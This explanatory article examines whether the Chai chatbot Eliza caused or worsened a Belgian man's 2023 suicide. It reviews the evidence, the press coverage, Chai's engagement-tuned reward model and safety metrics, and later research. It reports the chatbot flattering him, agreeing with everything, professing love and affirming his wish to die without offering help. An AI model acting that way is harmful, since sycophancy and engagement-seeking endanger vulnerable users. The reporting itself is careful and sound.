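# Did the Chai chatbot "Eliza" cause a Belgian man's suicide in 2023, or worsen distress he already had?

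## What is known about the death and the conversations with Eliza?

In early 2023 a Belgian health researcher in his thirties, married with two young children, died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Eliza was a character on Chai, a phone app from Chai Research, a small company in California. The death became public on 28 March 2023, when the French-language daily La Libre Belgique published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), an interview with his widow. The newspaper gave the couple the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire.

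Claire said that her husband, Pierre, would still be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. News sites in several countries soon reported as fact that a chatbot had driven a man to his death. Journalists at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, who had known of the case for weeks, thought there was too little evidence to say so. Pierre had been struggling for about two years before he found the app, and very few people have read the conversations.

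(Anyone in Belgium who is thinking about suicide can call the Suicide Line on 1813. Most other countries have a similar number.)

### The two years before

Claire said everything was fine until about two years before Pierre's death. He had started a doctorate with his employer's encouragement, but his enthusiasm faded, the results of his latest publication fell short of his hopes, and he put the thesis on hold.

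Climate change took its place, and Pierre read whatever he could find on it. His favourite authors were Jean-Marc Jancovici and Pablo Servigne, who write in French about energy and the collapse of industrial society. He always kept *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on how a finite planet would limit economic growth, within reach. Claire called it an obsession. He stopped believing that people could solve global warming, cut himself off from his family and became very religious.

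Pierre also came to put all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence, but La Libre's account is not quite consistent about when. Claire described this hope as part of his decline before he began talking to Eliza, while the journalist wrote near the end of the article that he had acquired the conviction through Eliza. The order matters because it determines whether the chatbot reinforced a belief he already held or introduced it, and the article doesn't otherwise make clear which account is right.

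About a year before his death, and long before he used the chatbot, Pierre went through a period so difficult that Claire pushed him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment. Claire recalls that the psychiatrist called him "an original", meaning roughly an eccentric. La Libre did not report what the crisis was or whether Pierre was suicidal at the time. He also saw another psychiatrist occasionally, but the paper gave no diagnosis or dates. The Flemish newspaper De Standaard, in an article that a reader translated as *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, reported a history of psychological difficulties without giving details.

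### Six weeks with Eliza

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that its maker offers as a friend or partner. Chai had many of them, and users could also write their own. Vice's article on the case, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms involving AI), listed characters such as a goth friend and a possessive girlfriend. The app's default bot was called Eliza, but a search for that name also brought up several Elizas that users had made, with different personalities. La Libre did not specify which Eliza Pierre talked to.

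Chai's Eliza shared only its name with ELIZA, a program that MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's program looked for a keyword in what the user had typed and turned it into a simple phrase or question. When that failed, it used stock prompts such as "tell me more". The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect* recounts that people who tried the program still told it intimate things about their lives. Psychologists and programmers now use "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feelings that it does not have. Chai's Eliza ran on a large language model, which can write fluent text on nearly any subject, and this made it much easier to credit with understanding or feelings.

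Pierre told his wife, Claire, that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she should not worry. At first she paid little attention. He then began typing more and more frantically on his phone or laptop, morning and evening, until he had time for nothing else. Claire compared it to a drug. She and her relatives learned what he and the chatbot had been writing to each other only after his death, when they found the conversations on his devices.

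La Libre also read the logs, which start as a rational discussion about overpopulation, the limits of growth and what new technologies could do about such crises. Eliza's replies almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning. They flattered him and never contradicted him, and its journalist had the impression that they pushed him further into his worries.

The conversations then became stranger. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". In another reply, it promised that it would stay with him forever and that the two of them would live as one person in paradise.

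At some point the conversation turned mystical. According to Claire's description of the logs, it was Pierre who first proposed a bargain: he would give up his life, and in return Eliza would look after the Earth and use AI to rescue the human race. La Libre did not print the chatbot's answer.

Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics and law of AI at Vlerick Business School in Belgium, gave her reading of the exchanges to La Libre journalist Lovens (2023) in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. She mentioned replies in which Eliza claimed to remember earlier conversations, and one in which it told Pierre that he must separate his mind from his body. She also said that after the word "suicide" came up, the conversation went on as if nothing had happened. *We will live as one in heaven*, from the national news agency Belga, similarly reports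 that Pierre shared his suicidal thoughts and the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

The last exchange fits that description. The chatbot asked questions that assumed he wanted to die, and he confirmed that he still wanted to join Eliza. In the lines La Libre printed, the chatbot never directed him to a person or a helpline. The newspaper gave no times for the messages, so it is unknown whether he died hours or days after the last one.

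In that exchange, Pierre wrote that he had been suicidal once before, after a Bible verse that he took for a sign from Eliza. He also agreed that he had been thinking of Eliza during what reads like an earlier attempt. If both answers are accurate, that episode fell within the six weeks he talked with Eliza, which would be evidence against the view that he was already suicidal when he started using the app. But he was in acute crisis when he typed these answers, the program was steering the conversation, and the article contains nothing to check them against.

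### Who saw what

The story reached the press through De Ketelaere. She had appeared on Terzake, a VRT current affairs programme, to talk about ChatGPT, and had called for more accountability and transparency from the big technology companies. Claire's father heard her and emailed her about his daughter and son-in-law. Shocked, De Ketelaere met the family and then put them in touch with La Libre. The interview lasted a good two hours. Claire's parents were there, and Lovens noted that De Ketelaere was too.

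Some kinds of evidence about the case are stronger than others. The chat logs are the strongest, because they recorded the conversations as they happened and don't rely on anyone's memory. But one newspaper read them and published only a handful of lines from six weeks of near-constant typing. Readers cannot tell how typical those lines are, or whether the chatbot gave more sensible replies in between.

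Claire's testimony covers much more. She lived with Pierre throughout and is the only public source for the two years before Eliza. She spoke a few weeks after losing her husband, having just read the logs, and had told the paper that she wanted to spare other people what he had gone through. These circumstances don't make her unreliable about what she saw. For instance, she disclosed the earlier crisis, though it complicates her own conclusion.

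The weakest item is the opinion of the psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time. La Libre reported in a single sentence that this psychiatrist shared Claire's feeling, without a name, a quotation or any reasons. The article does not even make clear whether the journalist spoke to the psychiatrist or heard about the opinion from the family. (What such opinions can prove about causes is a separate matter.)

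De Ketelaere's theory also deserves some caution. She noticed "human" touches in the replies, such as exclamation marks and a complaint that work sucks, and concluded that somebody was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She then learned from online discussions among people who made characters for the platform that they could not type messages into a live conversation, only supply samples of human dialogue beforehand. In her interview with Lovens she still spoke of manipulation and the dark web. Chai was an ordinary app, which reporters downloaded for *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. A language model can write "Oh, God no…" without a person's help because it learned to write from human text. De Ketelaere offered no evidence that a person had interfered in Pierre's conversations.

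VRT did not join the coverage. Tim Verheyden, who covers the social effects of technology there, explained why in an article the following week. VRT and the magazine Knack had both known about the case for weeks before La Libre published, but neither had been able to examine the link between the chatbot and the death objectively. VRT was preparing an interview with Claire and first put background questions to the intermediary, an unnamed AI expert whom the family had contacted. It asked whether Pierre had psychological problems before he discovered Eliza, whether he could have had a psychosis, and whether he was taking psychiatric medication, which can also affect behaviour.

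The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and said the point was to discuss how to prevent another such case, not to examine this one. VRT decided not to take part without answers, and by then it was no longer welcome. Verheyden concluded that the published excerpt shows at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre, and that somebody was pushing a story that was a little too simple.

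VRT had just missed the interview, so it had its own reasons to find fault with it. Even so, any clinician would start with the same questions, and the answers matter no less because a grieving family has good reasons not to give them. La Libre told its readers that Claire had not avoided any question, however sensitive. Its article mentions the visit to the emergency department, which partly answers VRT's first question, but it doesn't mention psychosis or medication. Either the journalist did not ask about these or the paper did not print the answers.

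### How the story hardened

The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) blamed a program that Pierre had not been using. He had been talking to Eliza, which ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had no part in it. On 29 March The Brussels Times corrected its statement that OpenAI had developed the technology, but copies of the article still carry the old headline. The mistake came partly from the original interview in La Libre, whose introduction had described Eliza as a chatbot using ChatGPT technology.

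La Libre's wording about the cause became stronger within the week. On 28 March, Lovens (2023), in *S’approprier l’intelligence artificielle et l’encadrer*, described a suicide "consécutif à" an exchange with a chatbot, which can mean little more than that the suicide followed the exchange. Three days later, in a round-up of the week's AI news, *Des risques majeurs pour l’humanité*, Lovens (2023) wrote that an app of this type was "à l'origine du suicide" (at the origin of the suicide) and that Eliza had incited Pierre to join it in the afterlife. He cited no new evidence for this stronger claim.

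Other outlets went further. The original headline in De Standaard, which the AI Incident Database lists, translates as "Chatbot incites Belgian to suicide", but the article itself said only that the chatbot seemed to encourage Pierre's idea of a sacrifice. *Belgian man’s conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* said the chatbot suggested the sacrifice. Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* said Eliza repeatedly urged him to kill himself, which goes well beyond the published lines. Some errors instead overstated Pierre's own distress. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* said he had severe depression, a diagnosis that La Libre never reported.

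Reference databases then repeated the stronger version of the story. AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* reports that the chatbot encouraged the man to die for the health of the planet. It dates the incident to 27 March 2023, the day before La Libre's article, but Pierre had died some weeks earlier, on a date that Claire chose not to give. The OECD's AI incident monitor has a partly machine-written entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*. It states that the death "directly resulted" from the interaction, then in the next sentence that the chatbot "indirectly led" to it. It also describes Eliza as running on GPT-J in one paragraph and as based on ChatGPT in the next.

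No official finding exists to check these accounts against. Mathieu Michel, a Belgian minister, spoke to the family and called the case a serious precedent. There is no public record of an inquest, a prosecution, a lawsuit or any later statement by the family, though a prosecutor may have opened and closed a file without publicity. All seven reports in the AI Incident Database date from 2023, and they rely on La Libre for the contents of the chat logs.

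## How was the chatbot built, and what did Chai do after the death?

Chai's staff explained how their chatbots worked in three papers between March and June 2023, describing in some detail how the app chose a reply and what Chai wanted its replies to achieve. They did not mention Pierre in any of the papers, and no source shows which exact version of the system he talked to.

Chai had a handful of employees at the time, but co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice for *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) that the app had 5 million users. Users could send 70 messages a day for free. According to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), the app constantly pushed them to subscribe for €14 a month. Chai therefore had a financial interest in long conversations, and it tuned its chatbots to produce them.

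### From a message to a reply

GPT-J, the open model behind Eliza, had learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Chai trained it further on novels and other literature. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, reported that ordinary conversation data made the replies bland, while fiction made them more captivating. (Beauchamp told Vice that Chai had trained its AI on the world's largest conversational dataset. In the paper, users' conversations trained a second model, which picked among the replies.)

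A character such as Eliza was a description that Chai's software gave this model along with the conversation. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) explained that a user created a character by choosing a name, a picture and keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", then shared it with everyone else on the app. Vice found that users could also write the character's first message, give it facts to remember and add a prompt to shape new conversations. The goth friend and the possessive girlfriend ran on the same kind of model as Eliza, with different instructions.

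When a user typed something, GPT-J wrote four possible replies. A smaller language model, called a reward model, gave each of them a score, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. For a reply r after a conversation h, the score was

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h),

which is the estimated probability that the reply was "engaging" (y = 1).

Chai used data from 50 million partial conversations to judge which replies were engaging, rather than paying people to rate them. A reply could count as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, or if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. Chai tested these definitions on separate groups of new users and followed them for thirty days. The table compares each group with people who got the same chatbot without a reward model.

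| A reply counted as engaging if the user | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on the retention figures was about 4.5 percentage points. In other tests, Irvine and colleagues made conversations up to 70% longer.

This score did not take the user's wellbeing into account, so a reply that kept a frightened person typing earned the same label as one that made somebody laugh. Chai did not report measuring agreement or flattery, so the papers don't show whether it trained Eliza to agree with people. That is plausible, because the replies that La Libre read almost always agreed with the user, and people may well talk longer to a chatbot that agrees with them. The reward model could only choose among GPT-J's four drafts,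 so if all four were bad, the user got a bad reply.

The measurements also partly missed people who used the app as heavily as Pierre did. Of the 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500 and 0.1% (about 500) had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations could skew the average conversation length, one of Chai's main measures of success, Irvine and colleagues sensibly left out every conversation of more than 100 messages when they calculated it.

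Pierre may not have talked to exactly this system. Lu and colleagues listed major updates to the model and its safety design in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. Pierre died some weeks before late March, so he most likely used the October version. But Chai also ran experiments that gave users different versions, so his may or may not have included a reward model.

### Was somebody manipulating Pierre through Eliza?

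De Ketelaere's theory of a human manipulator rested on what the people who made characters could do in advance, since they could not type replies live. She told Lovens that they could import sample dialogue and choose traits such as "jealous" or "controlling", and that one of them called himself "Pervert Bully". She also called Eliza's claim to remember earlier conversations a lie, because a chatbot does not remember.

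She was right about the tools. If Pierre opened one of the Elizas that users had made, a stranger did write its personality, and anyone who writes a possessive character can expect it to give possessive replies. But the stranger would have written it in advance for any user, without knowing that Pierre existed. Neither Chai's papers nor the press reports describe a feature that let a character's author steer another user's conversation.

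Her other clues have more ordinary explanations. Chai's models received the earlier messages in a chat along with each new one, so a chatbot's claim to remember something could be true, at least for recent messages. The "human" touches are what one would expect from a model trained on novels, where people complain about work, get jealous and promise to love each other forever. The papers do document an effort to hold users' attention, but Chai made that effort itself and published it under its own name.

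### The crisis message

De Standaard's journalists tested the app before Chai changed it. They made a character called Shirley and pretended to be depressed. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times and then encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested contacting a helpline. The journalists had designed the character and led the conversation, so the test shows that Chai's software could produce such replies, but not how often it did.

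They sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, Chai's other co-founder, apparently late in the week before La Libre's article. Rialan answered that Chai meant its bots to be friends, had never intended to harm anyone, and was a very small team working hard on safety. A few days later he sent De Standaard a second screenshot as proof that the app had been showing a warning since Monday whenever somebody mentioned suicide. That Monday was probably 27 March, the day before the death became public.

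Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" to add this crisis message as soon as it heard about the death. That may well be true, but De Standaard's screenshot reached the company in the same few days, and nobody has published when Chai first learned about Pierre. Beauchamp said that when any user discussed something potentially unsafe, Chai would show a helpful text underneath, as Twitter and Instagram did. He sent Vice a picture in which a user asked a character called Emiko what it thought of suicide. Emiko replied that it was "pretty bad if you ask me", and suicide hotline details also appeared.

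Adding text underneath a chatbot's reply doesn't change the reply itself. When Vice's reporters tried the app after Chai made this change, it still gave them harmful information about suicide. Their article is inconsistent about how much prompting this took, with "very little prompting" near the top and explicit requests further down. Insider also tested the app after the change and still got harmful replies.

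Rialan, whose name Vice spelled "Rianlan", said, "It wouldn’t be accurate to blame EleutherAI’s model for this tragic story," because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the result of Chai's own efforts. Some outlets dropped the second half, so it looked as though Chai was denying that its AI was to blame. In the full remark, Rialan defended another organisation's model and took responsibility for the tuning, and Irvine and colleagues' paper supports his account. He did not say that the tuning had caused the death.

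### What Chai counted as safe

In April 2023, within weeks of the news, Chai published *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk et al., 2023), a paper on whether safety measures drive users away. Chai put five versions of the chatbot on its app and used an automatic classifier to rate 10,000 replies from each. A version's safety score was the average probability that a reply was harmless.

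GPT-J, after its training on novels, had a safety score of 50.5%. Further training on safer literature raised the score to 60.0%, and 13.7% more users came back after thirty days. Chai then trained that version on characters' replies that users had rewritten in the app. Training on only the safe rewrites gave a safety score of 70.2% and retention 20.6% above the original. Training on all of them lowered safety to 45.7% but raised the retention gain to 27.6%. Chai then gave this last version a filter that rejected unsafe responses, which raised safety to 62.2% and the retention gain to 34.5%, the highest of the five versions.

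Lu and colleagues concluded that a moderate amount of safety is good for business. The filter results support this, though the paper gives no margins of error. But Chai lost users when it cleaned up the training data, compared with leaving the unsafe rewrites in, so it didn't always have a commercial incentive to make the chatbot safer.

The definition of "safe" matters more to Pierre's case than the scores do. The categories Chai used to clean its training data were hate, sex and violence, with a few subtypes, and did not include self-harm. The classifier that produced the scores looked for toxic language, so it would probably have passed a tender promise that a man and his chatbot will live as one person in paradise.

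Chai's safety framework, which followed in June, did include self-harm, but Lu and colleagues measured safety by the fraction of all words in a day's conversations that appeared on a list of "not safe for work" terms. They reported that this fraction fell after each major update. An affectionate invitation to die could score as perfectly safe, and safer than a reply that named suicide to argue against it. They also wrote that Chai screened new characters by running thousands of old conversations through each one and discarding any whose replies a classifier flagged. They did not say whether this screening existed when Pierre was using the app, and they did not mention the crisis message.

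*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on Chai's models, still compared chatbots by engagement, measured as how many users came back and how much time they spent.

(The app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in October 2023 and was back on Apple's by the 25th, according to PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023). The site gave no reason for the removal and did not connect it with the death.)

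### What the Australian regulator found

The best later evidence about Chai's safeguards comes from Australia. In October 2025 the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required four makers of companion chatbots to explain how they protected children. The regulator published a summary of their answers in March 2026, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September 2025. The questions were about children, but the data are worldwide unless the report notes otherwise.

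eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. This is exactly what Beauchamp had said the crisis message would do. Chai reported 6.5 staff responsible for trust and safety, a figure that included engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. It also had no tools for detecting self-harm in users' messages on 22% of its models.

Chai's answers to eSafety do not quite fit the regulator's main finding. Chai said that when its software detected an intent to self-harm, a different model replied with "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". In another answer, it said only that this model told users their message was inappropriate. If the "resources" included a helpline, eSafety's finding is too harsh. eSafety did not test the apps, so its report can't show whether they did, but its press release repeated the finding without qualification.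 eSafety did not mention the 2023 feature. Chai may have removed it, it may have stopped working, or Chai may have left it out of its answers.

Chai also said it deliberately did not use sentiment analysis, software that tracks whether a user's messages are becoming more negative. It called this "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it looked for the intention behind a message instead. This reasoning has some merit, since many people use the app to write stories and a mood tracker would flag every sad scene. But Pierre was not writing a story. He believed much of what he was typing, and a company that treats users' conversations as fiction could easily overlook someone like him.

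### Chai's safeguards since then

Chai told eSafety that it had since improved its system for user reports and begun to redirect messages linked to certain harms in real time. It also stopped offering free chats in Australia as of 8 March 2026.

In a February press release, Chai (2026) described a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, and said its AI should point people to helplines, professionals, friends or family. The same release put Chai's annual recurring revenue at $68 million and its valuation at $1.4 billion. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release in the form of an interview, reported that by July revenue had passed $100 million a year, with a team of about 15. The app was then under review by Apple, and Beauchamp called the new version the safest Chai had ever released. The company said the whole team had worked from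 nine to nine on a Saturday to finish it.

In its *Safety Center*, an undated page on its website, Chai now promises more than Beauchamp did in 2023. The company says it scans every message for self-harm content and either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. It also says it sends a notification with crisis services to anyone who expresses an intent to self-harm. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of whether this works.

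## Did the chatbot cause the death or worsen distress that was already there?

Claire's claim was narrower than many of the headlines that grew out of it. She said Pierre would still be alive without Eliza. She did not say that nothing else was wrong, and Belga reported that she had been worried about his mental state before the heavy use began. People who argue about whether the chatbot "caused" his death may have any of these claims in mind:

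1. Eliza was the sole cause. The conversations explain the death without any other factor.
2. Eliza was a but-for cause. Without the conversations Pierre would not have died when he did, whatever else was also needed.
3. Eliza was a contributing factor. The conversations raised the risk of his death, though he might have died anyway.
4. Eliza failed to prevent the death. Pierre made it clear that he wanted to die, and the chatbot did nothing to help.

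Claire's own account rules out the chatbot as the sole cause, because it includes two years of decline and a visit to an emergency department. Of the four claims, the best supported is that the chatbot failed to prevent the death, at least based on the lines that La Libre printed. It may have given better replies at some other point in the six weeks. It is still disputed whether the conversations raised the risk, and whether Pierre would have lived without them.

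"Without Eliza" could mean without any companion chatbot, as Claire meant it, or with a better one. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the chat should have stopped, or shown Pierre a warning, as soon as the word "suicide" came up. If a warning would have saved him, then the lack of one was also a but-for cause of his death.

A chatbot can cause a death by worsening distress that was already there. Even if it only deepened a man's existing despair, he might not have died that month without it.

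### An example with invented numbers

Imagine 1,000 people in deep distress, each with a 1% chance of dying by suicide over some period. Ten of them die. Now suppose that the same 1,000 people had some exposure that raised the risk to 4%, so that 40 die. Ten of the 40 would have died anyway, and the exposure made the difference for the other 30. For any one of the dead, if nothing else is known about them, the chance that the exposure made the difference is

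(4 − 1) / 4 = 75%.

The exposure is not a sole cause here, since 96% of the people who had it survived, and it only amplified distress they already had. It is still probably a but-for cause of any given death. If it had raised the risk from 1% to just 1.5%, the chance that it was a but-for cause of a given death would be (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or 33%. It would then be a contributing factor, but most of the deaths would have happened without it.

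This calculation only works if the exposure caused the whole increase. If heavy users of a chatbot were sicker to begin with and would have had a 2% risk anyway, the chance falls to (4 − 2) / 4, or 50%. The calculation can also give too low a figure. If the chatbot prevented five of the original ten deaths, it would have caused 35 of the 40 deaths, or 88%.

Nobody knows either number for Pierre, so nobody can do this sum for him.

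### Reasons to think Eliza made a difference

The best evidence is in the conversation logs. Pierre had despaired about the climate for two years, but the bargain in the logs, in which he would give his life and Eliza would save the planet, depended on the chatbot. Eliza had also promised him a shared paradise. A book about the collapse of industrial society can deepen a reader's despair, but it can't exchange messages with him or offer him a bargain in reply.

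The chatbot also almost always agreed with his reasoning. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* reported that it went along with his "fears and delusions", though "delusions" was the journalist's word, not a diagnosis. Someone who is losing the ability to think clearly about a question needs other people to disagree with him, and Pierre had largely cut himself off from the people who would have.

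The timing is also consistent with the chatbot contributing to Pierre's death, since he lived through two years of distress and died after six weeks of talking to Eliza. But timing alone is weak evidence. Beauchamp said Chai had 5 million users, and at ordinary suicide rates we would expect several hundred suicides a year among that many people even if the app had no effect. The evidence in Pierre's case is stronger than timing alone because he and the chatbot were discussing his death.

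Claire is a good witness to how he changed, but nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Grief and hindsight also affect how anyone remembers the months before a death.

The reporting mentions two clinicians who had met Pierre, but only one, the psychiatrist he saw from time to time, is known to have had a view on the cause. That psychiatrist agreed with Claire and, according to La Libre, was very shocked to hear of the death. The shock is only mild evidence that Pierre had not seemed to be in danger, because suicide often surprises clinicians. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, cites a study in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied in their last week that they were considering it.

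Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, made the boldest public statement. He told the newspaper Le Soir that the case showed an extremely strong emotional dependence, "to the point of leading this father to suicide". Vice translated the remark and AlterNet repeated it. Dewitte also said that the conversation history included concrete exchanges about the nature and means of suicide, which goes further than most published accounts. It is unclear whether he had read the full logs or only the newspaper's excerpts.

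The dependence is the easier part of Dewitte's claim to support, because it matches Claire's description of those six weeks. But people can depend heavily on something without dying of it, and Dewitte's published remarks give no separate evidence that the dependence led to the death.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a well-known critic of language models, was more careful a week after the news. He called causality "murky" and said the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible, but thought it may have contributed. His main evidence was the last exchange. Marcus, who noted that he is not a clinician, argued that any competent professional would have seen an imminent danger and urged immediate care. He may well be right, but the chatbot's failure to do this doesn't show that Pierre would have been safer without it.

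### Reasons for doubt

Pierre was distressed long before he began talking to Eliza, and his distress may have been getting worse for unrelated reasons. If so, his frantic typing could have been a symptom of that decline. People who are becoming seriously ill often withdraw and fixate on one thing, and a chatbot was easy to fixate on in early 2023.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who became ill before he began using a chatbot heavily. He was already finding coded messages in online media when a clinic diagnosed a first episode of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). Six weeks into treatment, he had improved little and had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

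Even if illness drove Pierre to the chatbot, the chatbot could then have made the illness worse. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, treats compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms in themselves, which may come before an obvious crisis. Pierre's six weeks with the chatbot fit this description, but they could equally have been a symptom of his illness. It is very hard to tell which without knowing how he was from day to day.

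The mention of Eliza in Pierre's reasons for dying is also weaker evidence that the chatbot caused his death than it may seem. People have worked new machines into their delusions for at least a century. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) cites a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was connected to their beds by invisible wires. The idea of the machine shaped the content of their delusions but did not cause them. Nobody has established that Pierre was clinically deluded, but a person in despair can draw on a technology in the same way. Without Chai, he might have formed a similar idea from his religious reading. The comparison is limited, though, because Eliza replied to him and the influencing machine never replied to the patients.

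The earlier suicidal episode mentioned in the last exchange could support either side. Taken literally, Pierre's answers place it within his six weeks of conversations with Eliza, which favours a causal role for the chatbot. But he may have been thinking of something older, perhaps the crisis of the year before, and connected it to Eliza only afterwards. In that case, he was suicidal before he opened the app. Even if the literal reading is right, the sign he took to be from Eliza was a Bible verse, which the chatbot didn't write. This suggests that his own thinking contributed to the episode.

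Verheyden concluded at VRT that the story was a little too simple. That judgment holds up well, because the published lines cannot show whether the chatbot led Pierre or followed him. But his article argues only that the link was unproven, and some readers took it to mean that there was no link.

### Why suicide researchers reject single causes

No Belgian suicide-prevention specialist seems to have commented publicly on the case in 2023. The field's general position, according to Healthy Belgium, the public health institute Sciensano's health statistics website, is that suicidal thoughts "never have just one cause". They come from a mix of biological, psychological, social and psychiatric risks, offset by protective factors, and they come and go. The strongest single risk factor is an earlier attempt, so the date of Pierre's earlier episode matters a good deal.

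The World Health Organization also advises journalists not to reduce a suicide to one factor. It updated this guidance in September 2023, six months after the Belgian story, according to *WHO launches new resources on prevention and decriminalization of suicide* (2023), from PAHO, its regional office for the Americas. The WHO says single-factor explanations are inaccurate, and adds that vulnerable readers with the same problem may identify with the person who died. A headline that blames a chatbot or climate anxiety can reach many people who use chatbots, have climate anxiety, or both.

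Suicide has many causes, and the chatbot may still have been one of them. If five factors were all necessary for a death, each one is a but-for cause. According to the WHO's guidance, a reported reason may have been a significant factor.

The rule also applies to the rival explanation, that Pierre was already ill. Distress alone is a poor explanation for a suicide, because many people are distressed and few of them kill themselves. Healthy Belgium reports that 4.3% of people aged 15 and over in Belgium had seriously considered suicide in the twelve months before a 2018 survey. The suicide rate in 2021 was about 14 per 100,000. Even if everyone who died had come from that 4.3%, only about one in 300 people in that group would have died in a year. Pierre's risk was probably higher than theirs, but that doesn't explain why he died when he did. Possible explanations include Eliza, a worsening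 illness and an event that nobody has reported.

### What later research found in other people

Much more evidence about chatbots in general has appeared since 2023, but none of it comes from clinicians who examined Pierre. By December 2025, Speaking of Suicide had counted 11 suicides that public reports had connected with chatbots. Freedenthal stressed that these were "linked to, not caused by" chatbots.

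Moore and colleagues did the closest reading so far of conversations like Pierre's. They collected chat logs, some through a support group, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, had a language model label all 391,562 messages, and compared a sample of its labels with their own. The model matched the human majority 78% of the time, which is decent, but some labels may be wrong.

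The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers manually checked the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of them, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

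These patterns closely resemble the lines published from Pierre's logs. But Moore and colleagues only studied people who had come to harm, and had no comparison group and almost no medical information. They therefore can't tell how often heavy users get worse, or whether these 19 people would have got worse anyway. Long conversations might also lead to declarations of love, rather than the declarations making conversations longer. Many participants went through repeated crises while talking to their chatbot, and the researchers suspect that helpline numbers don't work for everyone, so a crisis message might not have saved Pierre either.

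Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 people, which two of the researchers read independently. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, describes 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 cases. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

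The 38 can't be turned into a rate, because staff wrote about chatbots only when the subject came up. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, said in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots tend to validate what users believe and that he was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", but that a causal link is difficult to prove. Some of the patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for instance with loneliness.

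*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current models by having them continue 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The models still produced the kinds of reply that Moore and colleagues had catalogued. Because the test covers only what chatbots write, it can't measure how the replies affect a reader.

Reviews draw cautious conclusions about whether chatbots cause such harm. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, gathered 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot echoes a user's language, tailors its replies and flatters the user until the two have built up a delusion together. But it concludes that existing reports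 "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis".

On the other side, Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. If both effects are real, we can infer very little about a particular man from the average effect across all users.

This research makes the proposed mechanism in Pierre's case much more believable than it was in March 2023. Chatbots agree with delusions, profess love and sometimes encourage suicide, and patients seem to get worse while using them. But none of these studies estimates the risk of suicide with and without a chatbot for someone in his condition, which the calculation in the invented example requires. Most of them also concern systems that are newer and far more capable than Eliza and have more safeguards.

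### What could narrow the question

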